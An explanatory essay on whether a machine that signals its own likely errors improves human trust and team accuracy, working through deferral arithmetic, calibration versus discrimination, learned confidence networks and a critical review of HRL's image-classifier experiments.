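# Whether a system that communicates its own limits improves trust and team performance at equal accuracy

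## How a team can improve when its machine does not

In many kinds of work, a machine proposes an answer and a person decides whether to use it. For example, software labels a medical image and a doctor signs the report, or a car steers itself and the driver can take the wheel. Researchers call the pair a human–machine team and score it on its final answers, after the person has accepted some of the machine's proposals and replaced others.

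A team can score higher without a more accurate machine if it gets a signal about which of the machine's answers are likely to be wrong. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), a study from HRL Laboratories in California, reported that a better signal of this kind raised both trust and team performance, although the image classifier was right 80% of the time with either signal.

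With the machine's accuracy fixed, a signal about its limits could improve the team's final answers, help people catch more of the machine's errors, reduce how often they take over unnecessarily, or raise the trust they report. These effects need not occur together. For example, a signal could raise trust ratings without having any of the other effects.

### Terms

An image classifier is a program that assigns each photograph to one category from a fixed list (bird, cat, truck). If it labels 50 photographs and gets 40 right on its own, its *machine accuracy* is 80%. If a person then replaces some of the labels and 46 of the final 50 are right, the *team accuracy* is 92%.

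*Self-assessment* is a machine's estimate, for each case, of how likely its answer is to be right. The estimate might be low for a blurred bird and high for a truck in daylight. The *confidence score* is the number or label that expresses this estimate, such as "35%" or "low" beside the word "bird". A typical neural network classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over its categories and picks the category with the largest share. That share, say 0.91 for "cat", is the *class probability* (or softmax probability). It resembles a confidence score, and developers often display it as one. In *deferral*, the machine hands a case to a person, for instance by showing a request for help whenever the confidence score falls below 50%.

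*Over-reliance* means leaving a case to the machine, or accepting its answer, when it is wrong. For example, a person might accept the label "deer" for a photograph of a dog. *Under-reliance* means taking over from the machine, or overruling it, when it is right, as when someone types "ship" for a photograph that the classifier had already labelled "ship". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, called roughly the same two failures misuse and disuse.

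### The arithmetic of handing cases over

If the person takes every case that the machine hands over and leaves the rest alone, then

team accuracy = (share kept by the machine × its accuracy on those cases) + (share handed over × human accuracy on those cases).

Suppose the person, working alone, labels 96% of images correctly, and the 80% classifier hands over 10 of the 50. On average, the person gets 9.6 of those 10 right. How many of the other 40 the classifier gets right depends on which 10 it hands over.

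| The ten images that the machine hands over | Right among the 40 it keeps | Right among the person's 10 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that it had right | 30 | 9.6 | 79.2% |
| Ten at random | 32 | 9.6 | 83.2% |
| Exactly its ten errors | 40 | 9.6 | 99.2% |

Machine accuracy is 80% in every row, and the person always labels ten images. Each time the machine defers an image it would have got wrong instead of one it would have got right, the team gets one more image right, a gain of 2 percentage points. With random deferral, the team is much less accurate than the person would be alone (96%), though the person labels only a fifth of the images. The team is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone when deferral is perfect.

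Subtracting machine accuracy from both sides of the formula gives the team's gain over the machine alone, which is the share of cases handed over × (human accuracy − machine accuracy), with both accuracies measured on those cases. Random deferral gains 0.2 × (0.96 − 0.80), or 3.2 points, and perfect deferral gains 0.2 × (0.96 − 0), or 19.2 points. So for a given amount of human work, the team gains more when the machine hands over cases that it would get wrong and the person would get right.

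### Calibration and discrimination

Whether the machine picks out its bad cases depends on the *discrimination* of its confidence scores, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. People easily confuse this with *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of success. If a machine is well calibrated, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

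If the classifier displays "80%" beside all 50 labels and 40 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But a person with time to check ten images can't tell which to check and might as well choose at random, which brings the team back to 83.2%. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same example with a constant 60% and extends it to language. If a model hedges every answer equally, its hedging can match its error rate without helping anyone judge a particular answer.

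Suppose the classifier now displays "60%" beside every right label and "55%" beside every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, since answers marked 60% are always right and answers marked 55% are always wrong. But its discrimination is perfect, so a person who spots the pattern reaches 99.2% accuracy.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score (C⁺) than a randomly chosen wrong answer (C⁻), with a tie counting half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes this as P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½P(C⁺ = C⁻). The classifier that always displays "80%" ties every time, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. The 60/55 classifier scores 1.

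Developers can often repair calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores. Discrimination is harder to fix, because rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't rank errors any lower. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 97% over 554 decisions in an image-based placement task but was right 53% of the time. Rescaling brought the average confidence down to 53% but did not improve discrimination, as measured by AUROC, which went from 0.644 to 0.623. Good discrimination also doesn't guarantee good calibration. On questions about medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that the method with the best discrimination was among the worst calibrated on several models.

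Calibration still matters when a person acts on the machine's confidence score. Someone who is right 96% of the time should keep the machine's answer only if its chance of being right is higher than that, and that comparison is wrong if a stated 97% is really 53%. The clinical study therefore recommends prioritizing discrimination when setting a threshold for abstaining and calibration when showing scores to clinicians. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that, for some data distributions, a rational person can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence alone. The machine's scores also have to align with the person's confidence in their own judgement. In a follow-up experiment with 703 people playing an online card game, closer alignment was associated with better decisions (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility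 of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025).

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested discrimination directly, with machine accuracy held constant. Their 110 participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots, judged which of four colours was most common, then saw an AI's answer with its confidence score and could change their minds. Participants averaged 55% before the advice. For four of the five groups the AI was right 66% of the time, and only its AUROC differed:

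| AUROC of the AI's confidence | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.76 | 69% |
| 0.89 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 78% |

That is good evidence for the mechanism, but under favorable conditions. The program showed the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so participants had ample opportunity to learn how reliable the scores were. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far above the range that Yona and colleagues give as typical for language models on factual questions, 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the model's correct answers. If a machine in a team handed those questions to a person instead, each would be an unnecessary takeover.

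### When the person fails on the same cases

The formula uses human accuracy on the cases handed over, and the person's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that. Someone who labels 96% of 50 images correctly gets two wrong. If both are among the classifier's ten errors, perfect deferral yields 40 + 8 = 48 right answers, or 96%, which is no better than the person alone. If a less skilled person gets all ten wrong, the team stays at the classifier's 80%, however precisely the machine identifies its errors.

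People and machines tend to get the same things wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human judgements on 3,957 items from tasks such as detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans. Panels of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the panels were right only 36.7% of the time.

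Shi and colleagues compute the ceiling for any rule that chooses between the model's answer and the people's. It is the share that the model gets right plus the share that only the people get right, which here is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. The ceiling would have been about 87% if the panels had been as accurate on Sonnet's errors as they were overall. Actual selection rules fell far short of the ceiling. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate source alone. The study also found that better-calibrated scores did not necessarily identify more errors.

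In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove that, under their statistical model, once the errors of person and machine are too strongly correlated, no rule that combines their answers and confidence scores can beat the better of the two. The threshold has a simple form, roughly the accuracy the two share, only when both are barely better than guessing. That form does not hold for a classifier that is 80% accurate, although the paper's own illustration applies it to one. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better partner alone. The correlation is also hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts meant to make language models' forecasting errors differ from people's, but the correlation turned from positive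 to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

### Why the most accurate machine may not be the best teammate

A hypothetical classifier is right on only 70% of the 50 images but passes exactly its 15 errors to the person. The team gets 35 + 14.4 = 49.4 images right, or 98.8%, compared with 83.2% for the team whose classifier is 80% accurate and defers at random. The team with the less accurate classifier does better, but the person has to handle five more images.

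Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), reach a similar conclusion from the way developers train classifiers. (Their analogy is tennis, where the top-ranked player need not be the best doubles partner.) In their model the person either accepts the machine's answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. If the machine's answer is right with probability p and the person's own answer with probability a, accepting earns p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting therefore pays whenever

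p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

With a perfect human, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the line falls at 0.75. The person ignores the machine's answer below that line, so the machine's accuracy there does not help the team. Ordinary training improves accuracy on both sides of the line. A classifier of limited flexibility may help the team more by giving up accuracy below the line to get more answers right above it.

The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but the experiments support it less well. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff, calculated from the classifier's own probabilities, and simulated the human partner. On an artificial dataset that they built to match the argument, a linear classifier lost 16.5 points of accuracy while the realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real-world datasets, the realised payoff fell with both types of classifier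 they tried. On hospital mortality data, for example, it fell from 0.80 to 0.765 even though the expected payoff rose.

The fifth group in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment provides better evidence that a less accurate machine can make a better partner. Its AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99, and its participants reached 78% accuracy. That matched the best of the four groups whose AI was right 66% of the time and beat the other three. Li and Steyvers also derive a limit to this advantage. If the person's own answers are close to worthless, the best policy is always to follow the machine, and then only the machine's accuracy matters.

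A team's performance also depends on what people have already learned about the machine. Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, reports experiments in which an update made the AI more accurate but lowered the team's performance, because the new version made mistakes in cases where people had come to rely on the AI.

### Why higher trust is not in itself a success

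*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) follows Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. *Reported trust* is the level that people state on a rating scale, such as 70 out of 100. Their behavior may not match their rating. For example, a driver can rate a car's automation at 70 and still never take their hands off the wheel.

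A person who completely trusts the 80% classifier accepts all 50 labels, making no unnecessary takeovers but letting ten errors through, and the team scores 80%. A person who does not trust it at all relabels everything, letting no machine errors through but making 40 unnecessary takeovers, and the team scores 96%. Praise that only raised trust in the classifier would move people from the second behaviour towards the first. This would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance and, in this example, make the final answers worse. Over-reliance and under-reliance can fall together only if people get information that helps them distinguish the ten wrong labels from the forty right ones.

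The usual goal is therefore *calibrated trust*, which means that people's trust and reliance match what the machine can do. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe it as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. Achieving this can mean lowering trust in some of the machine's outputs. Someone with calibrated trust might accept the classifier's ship labels, which are nearly always right, and check its aeroplane labels, which are often wrong.

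Trust ratings can also rise without any change in results. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which an AI's explanations or confidence ratings changed people's trust without changing accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues themselves warn that inflated trust could lead to over-reliance in later tasks. Studies that measure trust therefore also need to count the AI errors that people accepted and the correct AI answers that they replaced.

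## How the HRL classifier judges itself and asks for help

In experiments by Warmsley and colleagues at HRL Laboratories, a person and an image classifier together labelled 50 photographs from STL-10, a public collection with ten categories such as birds, ships and trucks. For each photograph, the screen displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the person had five seconds to decide whether to step in. If they stepped in, they typed a label, which became the team's answer. Otherwise the classifier's label stood. The screen showed the classifier's label and confidence score only after this, and the person then rated their trust in the classifier so far.

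When making a decision, participants saw whether the system requested help but not its confidence score. One program computed that score, another predicted the participant's trust, and a third determined whether to display a request. Each participant worked with two versions of the system. The "Unaware" version used class probability as its confidence score, and the "Aware" version used the output of a separate network trained to recognise the classifier's errors.

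### Why class probability runs high

A neural network classifier computes a raw score z for each category. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities: category i gets exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all categories. The class probability is the largest of these probabilities, so with ten categories it can't fall below 10%, even if the photograph is poor.

In practice it is usually far higher than that, and often too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Training penalises a network for any probability it fails to put on the correct category. Once the network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing its probabilities for those labels closer to 1. In one network, errors on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which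 its probabilities got worse.

They measured the problem by sorting answers into 15 bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. On a set of photographs with 100 categories, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 for an older five-layer design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found milder overconfidence in most later models, but it grew as the images became less like the training data. A classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) was still overconfident, with an average class probability of 98.1% on 1,000 images and an accuracy of 92.4%.

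Warmsley and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues for the claim that class probability is a poor method of self-assessment, but the findings they cite are about calibration. Picking out errors depends mainly on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

### Training a second network to recognise errors

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, did address the ranking. They argue that the class probability tends to be high even when the label is wrong, because it is by definition the largest probability available. They propose using the true class probability instead, which is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category. The two are equal when the label is right. But if a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 70% for "deer" and 20% for "dog", the class probability is 70% and the true class probability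 is 20%.

If the true class probability is above 50%, the label must be right, because no other category can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of categories, the label must be wrong. With ten categories, a label can be right or wrong when the value is between 10% and 50%.

Nobody knows the correct category of a new photograph, so the system has to estimate this quantity. Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to do so:

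1. They train the classifier as usual and then freeze it.
2. They take the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer and pass them through five further layers, which output a single number between 0 and 1.
3. They adjust these layers to minimise the average squared difference between that number and the true class probability, which they can calculate for the training images.
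4. They copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy as well, leaving the original untouched.

The original classifier never changes, so it makes the same errors with or without ConfidNet. This suits an experiment meant to vary self-assessment while holding machine accuracy fixed.

HRL kept the second network but gave it a simpler target, 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Warmsley and colleagues took this target from a 2021 version of *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023). Webb and colleagues were modeling human confidence, and they trained one network's two outputs, a label and a confidence score, together.

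The table shows what a confidence network would learn to output under different targets, for the mislabelled dog and for a ship that the classifier labels correctly with a score of 97%.

| Target | Ship labelled "ship" | Dog labelled "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability (no second network) | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| True class probability | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Right or wrong (used by HRL) | 1 | 0 |
| Singh and colleagues' target, with α = 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

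The last row comes from Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, who wanted to remove the overlap between right and wrong labels while still recording how wrong each label was. Their target is 1 for every right label and p*/(p̂ + p* + α) for a wrong one, where p* is the probability of the true class, p̂ is the probability of the predicted class, and α is a penalty of zero or more. The target for a wrong label stays below 1/(2(1 + α)), so it never reaches one half, even with α = 0. On recordings of Indian classical music, discarding the 8% of answers with the lowest confidence raised the classifier's F1 score, averaged over categories, from 0.89 to 0.98.

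The degree of wrongness seems to be useful information. Corbière and colleagues also tried the right-or-wrong target that HRL later used, and it did slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it scored 47.95% on a measure of how well the network picks out errors, compared with 49.94% for the true class probability. They reason that an accurate classifier makes few errors to learn from, so it helps if each one carries more detail. This may matter less for HRL's classifier, which is wrong one time in five.

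A learned score can also be biased. Webb and colleagues compared images with strong contrast and heavy noise to images with weak contrast and light noise, adjusted so that their network was equally accurate on both. Its confidence was higher on the high-contrast images. Changing the range of contrast in the training images could remove or even reverse this bias. HRL's participants saw only hand-picked photographs with high contrast and a single clear object, which would not have exposed this kind of bias.

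### The alternatives to a second network

Temperature scaling is the simplest alternative. Developers divide all the raw scores by a single number T before applying softmax, choosing T on a separate set of labelled images so that the probabilities fit the outcomes as well as possible. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the categories. If the remaining probability in the examples above is split equally among the other categories, T = 2 lowers the top probability from 70% to 38% for the mislabelled dog and from 97% to 65% for the ship. The largest raw score remains the largest, so no label changes. In Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 points to 1.3.

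Warmsley and colleagues object that temperature scaling uses one global number, which can't tailor confidence to each image. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), temperature scaling also doesn't change how images rank by confidence, though that is strictly true only with two categories.

Dropout sampling runs the same classifier many times on one image, switching off a random selection of its neurons on each run. If the answers vary widely, confidence is low. An ensemble compares the answers of several separately trained networks in the same way. Both methods estimate confidence for each individual image, but they take more computation. Dropout sampling often needs dozens of runs per image, and an ensemble requires developers to train and run several networks. HRL chose the ConfidNet approach because it takes little computation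 and might work better on unfamiliar images.

The benefit in discrimination is small in Corbière and colleagues' own results, here as AUROC:

| Images | Class probability | Dropout sampling | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Road scenes | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.850 |

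Independent comparisons are less favourable still. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested ConfidNet, dropout sampling with 50 runs per image and several other methods on images that included corrupted photographs and types of object missing from the training data. Plain class probability was the best method overall, measured by the error rate among the answers that remain after filtering, averaged over all thresholds. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced method that consistently beat class probability across datasets. In *ShiftGuard*, error detection got worse when class probability was combined with a measure of how unusual an image's features were.

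HRL's premise that class probability is a poor guide to errors is therefore doubtful as a general claim, though it may still hold for HRL's classifier. Warmsley and colleagues show histograms for a subset of STL-10 images in which the class probabilities of right and wrong labels overlap heavily, while the learned scores cluster near 1 for right labels and near 0 for wrong ones. They don't report an AUROC, so this separation is hard to compare with the small gains in the table. They also compared only these two scores. Testing an Unaware classifier with temperature scaling would have shown whether part of its disadvantage came from class probabilities that were too high.

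### Predicting how much the person trusts the classifier

HRL's participants rated their trust after every photograph, but people at work won't keep doing that. Warmsley and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the rating. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. For each trial it receives

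- whether the classifier's label was right,
- the classifier's confidence score, and
- whether the person complied, meaning that they assisted when the screen requested it and left the classifier alone when it didn't.

The network reads a window of seven trials, so a session of 50 photographs yields 43 predictions. Warmsley and colleagues trained it on the eight participants in their first round of experiments. On a 0–100 scale, its mean squared error was 1.67 on validation data from that round and 3.3 for the eight participants in the second round. Its predictions were therefore typically off by about 1.3 and 1.8 points, the square roots of those errors.

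Those errors are very small, but the ratings may have been easy to predict. The screen showed people their previous and average ratings and asked for cumulative trust, which would keep each new rating close to the earlier ones. The article gives no simple baseline, such as always predicting the average rating. Warmsley and colleagues say they needed only the general trend.

A bigger difficulty is the first input, which is whether the classifier was right. The program can supply this in the laboratory because every photograph has a known label. In use, it is often unknown, since a system that could check its answers immediately would not need a person's help with them. The trust predictor needs only the outcomes of past cases, so it could work where the correct answer becomes known soon afterwards, as when a driver sees whether the car has stopped in time. It would be harder to use for medical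 images, where confirmation can take months or never come. The predictor could instead use whether the person overruled the machine, but then the person's mistakes would affect its predictions.

### Deciding when to request help

In the first round, the system displayed a request whenever the confidence score fell below a threshold, which started at 50%. If the person ignored a request, the threshold dropped by five points, making later requests rarer. If the person stepped in without a request, the threshold rose by five points.

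An image from Corbière and colleagues' paper shows how the two versions can diverge. It is a house-number digit that their classifier mislabelled, with a class probability of 59.6% and a ConfidNet score of 44.9%. (HRL's network, with its right-or-wrong target, would ideally score such an image close to zero.)

In the Unaware version, 59.6% is above the threshold, so the screen displays "I Do Not Need Assistance". If the person accepts this, the wrong digit becomes the team's answer. If they step in anyway, the team avoids the error and the threshold rises to 55%. Another unrequested intervention raises it to 60%, so a similar image would then trigger a request.

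In the Aware version, 44.9% is below the threshold, so the screen displays "I Need Assistance". If the person agrees to help, they type in the digit and the threshold stays the same. If they decline, the wrong label stands and the threshold falls to 45%, which is still just high enough to trigger a request for a similar image. A second refusal lowers it to 40%, and the system then labels such images without asking for help.

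The threshold thus adapts to what the person does, whether or not the person is right. Someone who wrongly ignores requests will get fewer of them, while someone who needlessly relabels everything will get more, including for images the classifier would have labelled correctly. The harm depends on the confidence scores. If they cluster near 0 and 1, as HRL's learned scores did, the threshold can move a long way without affecting many requests. Class probabilities often cluster near the top of the scale, and raising the threshold from 50% to 95% takes nine unrequested interventions.

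For the second round, Warmsley and colleagues replaced the threshold with a small three-layer network. The network uses the classifier's confidence in the current image and the trust predicted from the previous trial to predict whether the person will assist. They wanted the classifier to request help when it needed help and the person was likely to give it. On held-out data from the first round, the network's predictions were right 83.9% of the time for the Aware version and 82.9% for the Unaware version. This is only modestly better than always predicting "won't assist", which would have been right about three-quarters of the time because participants in that round assisted on only about a quarter of the photographs.

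The network also learned from what people did, whether or not it was the right thing to do. Its only information about whether an image needs help is the confidence score, so this rule, too, is only as good as the classifier's self-assessment.

### Giving cues only when trust is misplaced

HRL's system belongs to a line of research on adaptive trust calibration, in which a machine changes its messages according to how the person is behaving. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed giving people a warning only when their trust is misplaced. Let a be the machine's chance of success on a task and t the person's estimate of it. Let m be the person's own chance of success and m′ their estimate of that. Then

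- over-trust means t > m′ and m > a: the person thinks that the machine is better, but it is worse;
- under-trust means t < m′ and m < a: the person thinks that the machine is worse, but it is better.

Nobody can observe t or m′ directly, but the person's choice shows which is larger. Someone who hands a task to the machine presumably expects it to do better than they would. The system then only has to determine whether m or a is actually larger.

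When someone over-relies on a machine by repeatedly leaving it cases where it is likely to fail, Okamura and Yamada's system warns them, whereas HRL's first-round threshold rule would request help less often.

They tested the idea with an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint along a road, participants could let the drone look for potholes or inspect a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator displayed the reliability throughout. During the storm, the system gave a cue when someone chose automatic inspection and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea". A control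 group got no cues.

Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the analysis. The control group manually inspected 15% of checkpoints in good weather and 22% in the storm. This change was not significant, even though the indicator showed that the drone was now no better than chance. With the written message, manual inspection rose from 17% to 63%. It also rose significantly with the other cues, to between 37% and 42%, but only the written message produced a significantly higher rate than the control group's.

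Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written message and 60% without cues. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant, but this one is about what we would expect from the share of cases people inspected manually. People were right on 86% of manual inspections in the storm, so the expected accuracy is 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73% with the message and 0.22 × 86% + 0.78 × 50% = 58% without cues. The message did significantly improve sensitivity (d′), which measures how well the reports distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, to 0.92 compared with 0.38 without cues.

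Warmsley and colleagues summarise Okamura and Yamada's study as showing that adaptive cues improved trust and team performance. But Okamura and Yamada inferred trust from participants' choices rather than asking how much they trusted the drone, and they wanted the cues to reduce reliance on an unreliable machine.

In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), the same researchers tested the written message in both directions. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints while the weather changed twice. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The table shows the share of checkpoints people inspected manually.

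| Weather | Cues | First eight | Next eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The cues clearly helped people stop relying on the drone when the weather turned bad. The evidence that they also corrected under-trust is weaker. When the weather improved, manual inspection fell by 23 points with cues and by 14 without. Only the drop with cues was significant, but that doesn't show that the two groups, which had only 14 and 21 members, differed significantly from each other.

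In both experiments, the researchers controlled the weather and the drone's reliability, so the program had information about when people would do better than the drone. To get this information outside a simulator, a system would need reliable self-assessment and an estimate of the person's ability.

The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of giving cues selectively. The control group saw a reliability indicator at all times, but no group saw the written warning at all times, so the warning's wording may have mattered more than its timing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) came closer to testing this, using explanations that supported the AI's answer. Showing them only when a person's trust was low reduced under-reliance in those cases by 13–31%, compared with showing none. Showing them all the time was less useful, and in one task it increased under-reliance among people whose trust was low.

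## What the HRL experiments found

Warmsley and colleagues expected people to trust the Aware classifier more than the Unaware one, make fewer reliance errors of both kinds with it, and produce more accurate labels. All three predictions held in both rounds of experiments, each with eight people. The differences were large, and a few simple counts account for most of them. It is less clear whether people trusted the Aware classifier because it communicated its limits, since several things on the screen changed at once.

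### The two sessions

Each participant labelled one set of 50 photographs with one version of the classifier and a second set with the other. The versions were called R2D2 and Wall-E, and the researchers varied which name and set of photographs went with each. They chose both sets to reflect the classifier's usual strengths and weaknesses. The classifier labels ships correctly 99% of the time but aeroplanes only half the time. Both versions got about 40 labels right and ten wrong in a session.

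The experimenters asked participants to get the best team performance they could with as little effort as possible, and told them the machine would request help when its label might be wrong. After a practice run, participants worked through the 50 photographs, with five seconds to decide on each.

The screen showed a team score throughout. It started at 100 and was a running average across photographs. A photograph counted as 0 if the person stepped in when the classifier was right or didn't step in when it was wrong, and as 100 otherwise. An unnecessary takeover therefore lowered the score as much as an uncorrected error.

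Before each trust rating, participants saw the updated team score, the classifier's label and its confidence score, which was coloured on a scale from red to green. After each session, they answered nine survey questions about the classifier on a scale of 1 to 10.

### Results of the first round

Participants reported about 34% more trust in the Aware classifier than in the Unaware one. On average, they took over unnecessarily 4.1 times per session with the Aware classifier and 9.37 times with the Unaware one, and they left 2.37 and 4.75 machine errors uncorrected, respectively. Team accuracy was 95% with the Aware classifier and 90% with the Unaware one.

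All four differences were statistically significant in paired t-tests, which compare each person's two sessions. For trust, the p-value was 0.0002 and Cohen's d was 1.93, meaning the difference was nearly twice the standard deviation. A p-value that small depends on the t-test's assumption that differences between sessions follow a bell curve, and eight people are too few to check that. A permutation test doesn't need the assumption, but with eight people its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/256, or about 0.008, even if all eight trusted the Aware classifier more. That would still be well under the usual threshold of 0.05. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in trust, though the true difference could be quite far from 34%.

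The four results also overlap. If people always typed the right label when they stepped in, the only wrong answers left would be the machine errors they didn't correct. With 4.75 of those in 50 photographs, team accuracy would be 90.5%, and with 2.37 it would be 95.3%. The reported figures are 90% and 95%, so people must have typed the right label nearly every time, and the gain in team accuracy is the drop in uncorrected errors expressed as a percentage.

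The drop in unnecessary takeovers barely improved accuracy, because it mostly spared people from replacing a correct label with the same label. Warmsley and colleagues had predicted that better reliance would reduce both machine and human error, but people made hardly any errors to begin with. The drop did save people work. The averages imply about 12 takeovers per session with the Aware classifier and 15 with the Unaware one.

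The photographs were easy for people. By the same arithmetic, participants were right on at least 96% of the labels they typed, if the reported percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number. They could probably have matched or beaten the 95% team by labelling all 50 photographs themselves. So the experiment tests whether a signal can help people decide where to spend limited effort. It has little bearing on tasks in which people also struggle with the cases the machine finds difficult.

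### The score that participants saw

Warmsley and colleagues don't report the average final score, but their counts are enough to estimate it. With the Unaware classifier, people made 9.37 + 4.75 = 14.12 reliance errors in 50 photographs, which gives a score of about 72. With the Aware classifier, they made 6.47, which gives about 87. The table compares these estimates with two strategies that ignore the requests.

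| | Machine errors left uncorrected | Unnecessary takeovers | Team accuracy | Estimated final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stepping in | 10 | 0 | 80% | 80 |
| With the Unaware classifier | 4.75 | 9.37 | 90% | 72 |
| With the Aware classifier | 2.37 | 4.1 | 95% | 87 |
| Always stepping in | 0 | 40 | at least 96% | 20 |

With the Unaware classifier, participants scored about eight points lower than if they had never pressed the "Assist" button. Under this scoring rule, taking over raises the expected score only if the classifier is more likely to be wrong than right. The label was wrong in only 36% of takeovers in the Unaware sessions, compared with 65% in the Aware sessions. The Unaware classifier's requests and any other information participants had did help them choose when to take over. Fifteen random takeovers would have caught three errors, and participants caught more than five,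 but that didn't make up for their unnecessary takeovers.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If an uncorrected error were five times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, as it might be in medicine, the Unaware teams would have done much better than people who never stepped in. The Aware teams beat the Unaware teams under any weighting, because they made fewer errors of both kinds.

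The low score also matters because the Unaware classifier is the only comparison in the study. Both versions displayed requests for help, so the experiments compare a good signal with a poor one. No session had a classifier that labelled photographs without commenting on its need for help. Some of the 34% could therefore be trust that the Unaware classifier lost by giving bad advice. Warmsley and colleagues cite a 2001 finding by Yeh and Wickens that unreliable cues can make trust calibration worse.

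### Why the requests mattered so much

Participants decided whether to step in before they saw the classifier's label. They could see that a photograph showed a dog, but not whether the classifier had labelled it "dog". Apart from the request, their only evidence was what they had learned about the classifier's weak categories. A participant who noticed that it often mislabelled aeroplanes could take over on every aeroplane, but half of those takeovers would be unnecessary.

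If the screen had displayed the label first, participants would have immediately spotted "deer" under a picture of a dog. They could have corrected nearly all ten errors without any requests, leaving little for better self-assessment to add. Some real tasks resemble HRL's version. A driver, for example, usually can't see how a car's software has interpreted the road ahead. But a doctor reading a proposed diagnosis or a programmer reading generated code can see the answer, so a signal about its reliability is useful only if it adds something to their own inspection.

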